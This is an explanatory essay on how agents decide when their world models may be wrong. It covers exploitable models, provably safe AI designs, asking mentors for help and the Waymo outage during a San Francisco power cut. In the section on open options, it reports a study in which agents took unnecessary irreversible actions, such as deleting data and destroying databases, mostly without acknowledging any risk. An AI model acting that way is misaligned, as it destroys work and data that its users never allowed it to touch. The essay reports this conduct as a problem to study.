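By the main theorem, if an agent can adjust the probability of each action by any small amount, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies as reality does, or all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. The proof relies on small changes to a policy. If a change improves the policy according to the model but makes it worse in reality, the policies before and after it are an exploitable pair. If no such change exists, the model and reality must rank all policies the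 same way. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not help, because the same argument applies to them.

The theorem doesn't say how much an agent would lose, and many of the reversals may be trivial. The paper therefore also considers pairs of policies about which the model and reality disagree by more than some amount ε in each direction. Let δ be the largest error the model makes in the probability of any event at the next step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no such pair exists as long as the agent's planning horizon is at most

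*H* = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The horizon here is the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for an agent that values each step's reward 1% less than the previous step's.

A small error in a model can cause more harm over a longer horizon. For example, a machine pays 1 for each step it survives, until it breaks down permanently. One way of running it is safe, and the other has a 1% chance of breaking it at each step. The agent's model swaps these risks, so the agent chooses the dangerous way. Over 10 steps, it expects to earn 10 but earns about 9.5 on average. Over 100 steps, it expects 100 but averages about 63. The model's estimate of the breakdown risk per step is off by only one percentage point, and the agent sees no evidence of the error until the machine breaks.

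For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a safe horizon of 11. To plan about 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance, the agent would need a model about 100 times as accurate. Low single-step prediction error is therefore poor evidence that a long plan is safe.

These results cover only problems with finitely many states and actions. They prove that harmful reversals exist, but not that a particular planner will find one. The evidence that planners do find them comes from practice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reports that robot controllers optimised in simulation routinely exploit differences between simulated and real physics.

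### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers want proof that an AI system is safe before anyone relies on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that combine a world model, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The specification states mathematically which effects of the system's actions are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

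They argue that testing alone cannot provide such assurance, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions may change after the tests. But a proof applies to the real world only if the world model is good enough. They require the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, and preferably to allow for more possibilities than will occur. Uber's model failed this requirement because it left out jaywalking.

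Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models verified against the laws of physics rank higher still. Language models could write some of these models as probabilistic programs, much as Wong and colleagues' system does. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on facts about human cells that physical laws alone don't determine.

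They also give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this guarantees safety with a probability of about 90% over 100 steps but only about 37% over 1,000. The formula is correct, but someone has to supply ε, and a model that lacks a category contains no estimate of the harm this omission will cause.

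The second reply is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This supports that conclusion only weakly, because a system can carry out a harmful plan with a model that is accurate about that plan alone, while a proof of safety requires a model that is accurate about every way the harm could occur. The dangerous system's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot audit.

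The third reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This reply is the strongest of the three, because people can inspect and challenge a written assumption before an accident. It supports writing the model down, but it doesn't show that the model will be good enough for a strong guarantee.

Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list a set of things each person might do, without giving them probabilities. The verifier would then have to prove that the system is safe whichever of these things the person does. For the car in Tempe, the set could have included walking into the road at any point. It is hard to choose a set that includes jaywalking but still allows the car to drive past people on the pavement.

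The 2026 results on exploitable models raise another problem for this programme. If the verifier proves only that one policy is better than another in the world model, that policy may not be better in reality unless the model is accurate enough for the length of the plan.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose the patrol watches the north dock every night for 100 nights, and its model gives each night's landing an independent 0.7 chance of being there. Under that model, the probability that the patrol catches fewer than 40 landings is about one in seven billion. But if there is a 1% chance that the smugglers are watching the patrol and will avoid it, the probability of catching fewer than 40 is about 1%, and almost all of that comes from a possibility the model leaves out.

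Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for such cases. Let *X* be a catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report provides only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe *X* if the report's argument *A* is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is also 0.1%. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is 1% instead, the total is about one in 100,000, and in both cases nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

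A 0.1% chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Another study found errors in about 11% of sampled statistical results from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying mistakes. The chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, so the formula is more useful for showing that a tiny probability is unreliable than for correcting it.

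When a risk estimate is already close to zero, allowing for flaws in the argument behind it nearly always raises the total, because the real risk can't be much lower. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw could just as well mean that the real risk is lower than the estimate. They use the formula to examine arguments that particle colliders cannot destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If his argument had a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁷ for that figure to stand. Nobody could justify so much confidence with a single argument, though this is not evidence that colliders are dangerous.

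Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a background theory, a model and a calculation, any of which can fail. If the theory has a 0.1% chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the argument has about a 2.1% chance of being flawed. A computer-checked proof could remove nearly all the risk in the calculation, which would lower the total to about 1.1%. More checking of the proof could barely lower it further, because nearly all the remaining risk lies in the theory and the model.

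A second argument can reduce that risk if it fails independently of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two proofs that use the same world model aren't independent in this way, since a category missing from the model can make both wrong.

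## What to do when no available model fits

An agent that no longer trusts its models of the alternating device can decline every bet until it has a better one. Few agents lose so little by waiting. A robot submarine keeps drifting while it deliberates, and a patrol has to spend the night somewhere. Agents like these have to decide what to do while they look for a better model.

### Repairing the model

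*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) describes an imagined underwater vehicle, built for shallow coastal water, that strays into a region with strong currents, distorted sonar and kelp that can foul its propellers. Langley thinks such an agent needs four parts. The first carries out the mission using what the agent already knows. The second compares observations with expectations and detects, for example, that the vehicle keeps veering to the right. The third looks for the cause, which might be a cross-current or a misaligned propeller. The fourth changes only the faulty part of the agent's knowledge, perhaps by adding the current to the steering rules.

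The vehicle could find the cause by turning round. A cross-current that had pushed it to its right would then push it to its left, but a misaligned propeller would still pull it to the right. Langley assumes that most of the old model is still correct and that the change will last long enough for a repair to be useful.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested agents of this kind from 2019 to 2023, and *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes what it learned. Ten teams built agents. Six others devised changes to tasks, including games such as Monopoly and Minecraft, and kept the changes secret from the builders. In chess, a comparable change might be that every piece moves forward one square every three turns, or that a player who captures a piece also loses one.

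The evaluators compared each agent with a baseline that had no means of adapting. If *P* is a measure of performance such as the share of games won, their two main scores were

reaction = *P*(agent, after the change) / *P*(baseline, before the change)

improvement = *P*(agent, after) / [*P*(agent, after) + *P*(baseline, after)]

For example, if the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 30% after it, and the agent wins 60% after it, the agent scores 0.75 for reaction and 0.67 for improvement.

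Holder and colleagues report that agents' performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately, because some agents used methods that the change hardly affected. The patrol's coin toss is one such method, since it works equally well whether or not the patrol notices that the smugglers have started watching. The teams also taught their agents to describe what had changed, but this did little to help them adapt.

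*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports something similar for more recent agents. In software engineering, agents recovered from their first mistake 76% of the time whether or not they noticed it. When operating a computer, they recovered 18% of the time if they noticed and 16% if they didn't. Agents may be more likely to notice serious mistakes, which are harder to undo, so noticing could help more than these figures suggest. Even so, agents often fail to recover from mistakes they notice.

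Holder and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which people beat AI agents at physical puzzles with altered rules. Newer agents can do better than people in some unfamiliar games. In one game in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), the player must work out from the spread of an infection who is carrying it without symptoms. Over the first five attempts, an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 97 points against a reference score of 100, while the best human player averaged 58. The agent reached its top score on its first attempt, so it seems to have started with a good model that needed little repair. An agent using GPT-6 Astra averaged 57, and its results varied widely between trials.

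### Experiments and open options

Turning a submarine round is easy, but Ba's overconfident artist expects his experiment to lose money. He makes no effort because he blames the market, and he expects that trying effort 1 for one period would lose him half a unit of profit. If his model is wrong, he would instead gain half a unit in that period and in every later one. If he gives his model a 10% chance of being wrong, and one trial would settle the matter, the trial is worthwhile if he expects to keep working for more than nine periods. He can work this out without a better model, as long as he admits that his own might be wrong.

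An agent can also put off a decision that it cannot reverse. Suppose the patrol could permanently block the south dock. If the smugglers follow a habit, this is worth 20. If they are watching, they will move to the open coast and the patrol will lose 30. The patrol could instead wait a month, at a cost of 3, and find out which is true. If *p* is the probability that the smugglers are watching, the two choices are worth

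block now: 20 − 50*p*

wait, then decide: 20 × (1 − *p*) − 3

Waiting is better than blocking the dock now if *p* is above 10%, and better than giving up the idea if *p* is below 85%, so the patrol needs only a rough estimate of *p* to see that it should wait. But if the loss from the month's delay were 15, waiting would not be the best choice at any value of *p*. Keeping options open is worthwhile when delay does little harm and the agent will learn something from it.

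Agents often give up options unnecessarily. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 75% of the unsafe actions were irreversible, and practically all of them were unnecessary for the task. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. In 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Making a copy first would usually have taken almost no effort, and an agent can adopt that habit without any model of what might go wrong.

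### Acting on similar cases

An agent with no model of tonight may still remember nights that resembled it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, propose a rule that needs no list of possible states and no probabilities. The agent scores an action *a* by adding up how well it turned out in the past, giving more weight to situations that resemble the present one:

*U*(*a*) = Σ *s*(*now*, *q*) × *u*(*r*)

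The sum runs over the past situations *q* in which the agent chose *a*. The similarity of *q* to the present situation is *s*, and *u*(*r*) is the utility of the result *r*. An action the agent has never tried scores zero, so zero utility acts as an *aspiration level*, the utility of a result the agent regards as just good enough.

Suppose the patrol aspires to seize four crates a night, and tonight is foggy with a festival in town.

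| Past night | Dock watched | Crates seized | Utility | Similarity to tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy, festival | North | 8 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Clear, no festival | North | 0 | −4 | 0.2 |
| Foggy, no festival | South | 5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Clear, festival | South | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |

North scores 0.9 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.8 and south scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.6, so the patrol goes north. If it thought fog and festivals were irrelevant and gave every night a similarity of 0.5, north would score 0 and south 1.5, so the patrol would go south.

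The rule therefore assumes that the agent can already judge which situations are alike, which is much of what choosing an ontology involves. An earlier version of *Case-Based Decision Theory* derives the similarity function from a person's preferences, but an agent that doesn't yet know what it prefers can't do this. The rule also doesn't account for opponents who react. For example, smugglers who know that the patrol returns to places where it has succeeded will avoid those places.

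A case-based agent may settle for too little, as Gilboa and Schmeidler acknowledge in *Case-Based Optimization*. If the north dock yields five crates every night, its score keeps rising and the patrol never tries a nearby cove that would yield ten. With an aspiration level of six, the dock would score below zero after one night and the patrol would try somewhere else. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) extends the rule to judge an action by the results of similar actions, so good results at another cove could count in favour of this one.

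### Plans that hold up in many futures

Planners of climate policy and water supplies have few past cases that resemble the future they are planning for. They often face what RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, recommend examining a vast range of plausible futures and looking for near-term plans that do reasonably well across them. The planner simulates each plan in each future on a computer, finds the futures in which the plan does badly, and revises it. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

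A small version for the patrol has three futures. In Habit, 70% of landings are in the north. In Watching, the smugglers avoid any dock they know the patrol will watch. In Shifted, 60% of landings are in the south. The table gives each plan's regret in each future, which is how many more landings the best of the four plans for that future would catch, on average, over 100 nights.

| Plan | Habit | Watching | Shifted | Largest regret |
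|---|---|---|---|---|
| North every night | 0 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| South every night | 40 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Coin toss every night | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| North for ten nights, then coin toss if fewer than five catches | 1 | 5 | 14 | 14 |

If the patrol can accept a regret of 15, only the last plan is acceptable, and choosing it doesn't require estimating how likely each future is. The plan succeeds because it specifies in advance what evidence should change it, and RAND's methods strongly emphasize adaptive plans of this kind. An agent that applied Savage's minimax regret to these four plans would make the same choice, but the planner also uses the table to improve the plans. For example, the coin toss does badly in Habit, which is a reason to start in the north.

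The method assumes that somebody can list the important futures and simulate each one well enough to compare plans. It therefore suits an agent with many doubtful models better than one with none. Regret can also hide a gap in the list of plans. Suppose that in one possible future the smugglers use a beach that none of the four plans covers. Every plan would catch nothing there, so each would have a regret of zero and the table would not show the gap. If someone added a plan to watch the beach every night, the regret of the other four in that future would rise to 100.

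### Asking for help

Sometimes an agent can't experiment safely and has no relevant experience. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. No learning rule can guarantee a good result here, so the agent needs information from somebody else.

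*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent with a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent takes its models from the highest weight down until they cover more than a fraction β of the total weight. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03 and β is 0.95, it keeps the first three. It then finds the plan whose lowest expected value across these models is highest, as a maxmin agent would.

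Before acting, the agent also draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. It lets the mentor choose the action if this reward exceeds the lower expectation of its own plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a lower expectation of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event *E* that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident, provided that recognising it doesn't take too much computation. The agent will never be the first to cause *E*, with probability at least

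1 − (1 − β) / *w*(*E*)

Here *w*(*E*) is the prior weight of a model that matches the real world until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the true one, so it keeps its weight relative to the true model. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always includes this model, and the lower expectation of any plan that would cause *E* immediately is zero. Leike and Hutter used the same kind of model to trap AIXI in a foolish policy, whereas here it deters the agent from doing anything unprecedented on its own.

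The designers don't have to describe the accident or even think of it. But the agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones. If *w*(*E*) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within one part in 100 million of 1. The proof also assumes realizability, and no computer could run the agent with a class of models broad enough to make that assumption safe.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use no model of the world. They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many sections that the agent never asks for help in most of them, and makes the right action in each section independent of the others.

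They escape this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They also assume *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, π(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*s*, *s*′)

Here μ(*s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* avoids catastrophe in situation *s*, π is the mentor's policy, and *L* is a constant. In the 2025 version, the agent repeats these steps:

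1. A learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action.
3. If the distance to that situation is more than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random from time to time, so that the algorithm keeps learning.

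The learning algorithm makes few mistakes, and each adds at most *L* × ε to the chance of a catastrophe, because the agent asks for help whenever a situation differs by more than ε from those it knows. If *L* × ε is 0.001, for example, 50 mistakes add at most 5 percentage points.

The 2025 paper proves that this agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even in an environment with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. Over *T* steps, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the total shortfall and the number of questions both grow no faster than

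*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Both therefore become negligible as a share of *T*, but slowly. For a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 when *n* is 1 and about 530,000 when *n* is 10, so an agent with a ten-dimensional description might ask for help on more than half of its steps. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that data collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

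They also assume that the agent can measure perfectly how familiar a situation is. This is the most serious assumption for an agent that may have the wrong ontology. If the patrol's description of a night leaves out lookouts, a night when the smugglers have posted some can look identical to an ordinary one, and the patrol won't ask for help. The agent must be given distances between situations that reflect the right description, though it doesn't have to construct that description itself. Practical systems try to learn when to ask. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, train agents to detect and avoid states from which they can't recover unaided, as when a robot arm pushes an object off a table.

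### A city full of cars asking at once

All these proofs assume that the mentor answers before the situation changes. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when answers are slow. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage affected nearly a third of the city and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

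Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

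Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the outage, but confirms that the cars' requests for help contributed. It gives no figures for the number of requests or the length of the delays. The cars already had a suitable rule for dark signals, but Waymo had added the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. It says they worked well in smaller outages.

Asking a human for help can work well for years and then fail within an hour if too many agents ask at once. Suppose ten operators handle requests from a fleet of cars, and each takes 30 seconds to answer one, so they can answer 20 a minute. If the cars send 15 requests a minute, delays are usually short. At 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes. The theorems don't rule this out, because they only limit how many questions one agent asks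 over its lifetime. Many cars may ask in the same minute because they all run the same software, so anything that confuses one is likely to confuse the others.

The outage also shows that stopping can do harm. The off-switch game gives being off a value of zero, which is reasonable for a robot in a workshop but not for a car in a junction. In the harbour master example, waiting for her answer was worth 8 and searching at once was worth 4, so a delay that reduced the value of waiting by more than 4 would reverse the decision. It would also be unsafe for a car always to keep going, since Uber's car in Tempe should have braked much earlier than it did.

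Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Parking is a much better default than stopping in a traffic lane, but somebody has to work out in advance where a car can park and how it will get there. The company also began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks, and any error in the information will affect many cars at once.

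### Helpers who make the same mistake

More operators would have shortened the queue, but they don't help if they share the agent's wrong model. Cohen and Hutter, and Plaut and colleagues in both their papers, measure an agent's success against its mentor's. If the harbour master also believes smugglers use only the two docks, the patrol can learn from her perfectly and still miss every landing on the beach. Plaut and colleagues think a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

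Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy, in which an agent eventually does as well as possible even if its mentor isn't brilliant. The mentor only has to take safe actions and sometimes happen to take the best one. The result requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth, so the guarantee doesn't apply when the agent and its mentor have both overlooked the truth.

A second opinion is most valuable when its errors are independent of those in the first. A helper that learned from the same records as the agent, or is another copy of the same language model, will probably miss the same things.

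When an agent asks for help because it doubts its model, it should send the helper its original observations along with its own interpretation. If Uber's software had told a remote operator only that it had detected a stationary object of unknown type, the operator would have had no reason to think of a pedestrian. A few seconds of video would have been enough to recognise one. Cohen and Hutter give a reason to let the helper choose the action as well. A helper might never cause a complicated disaster by accident, but still fail to recognise one in a plan that the agent proposes.
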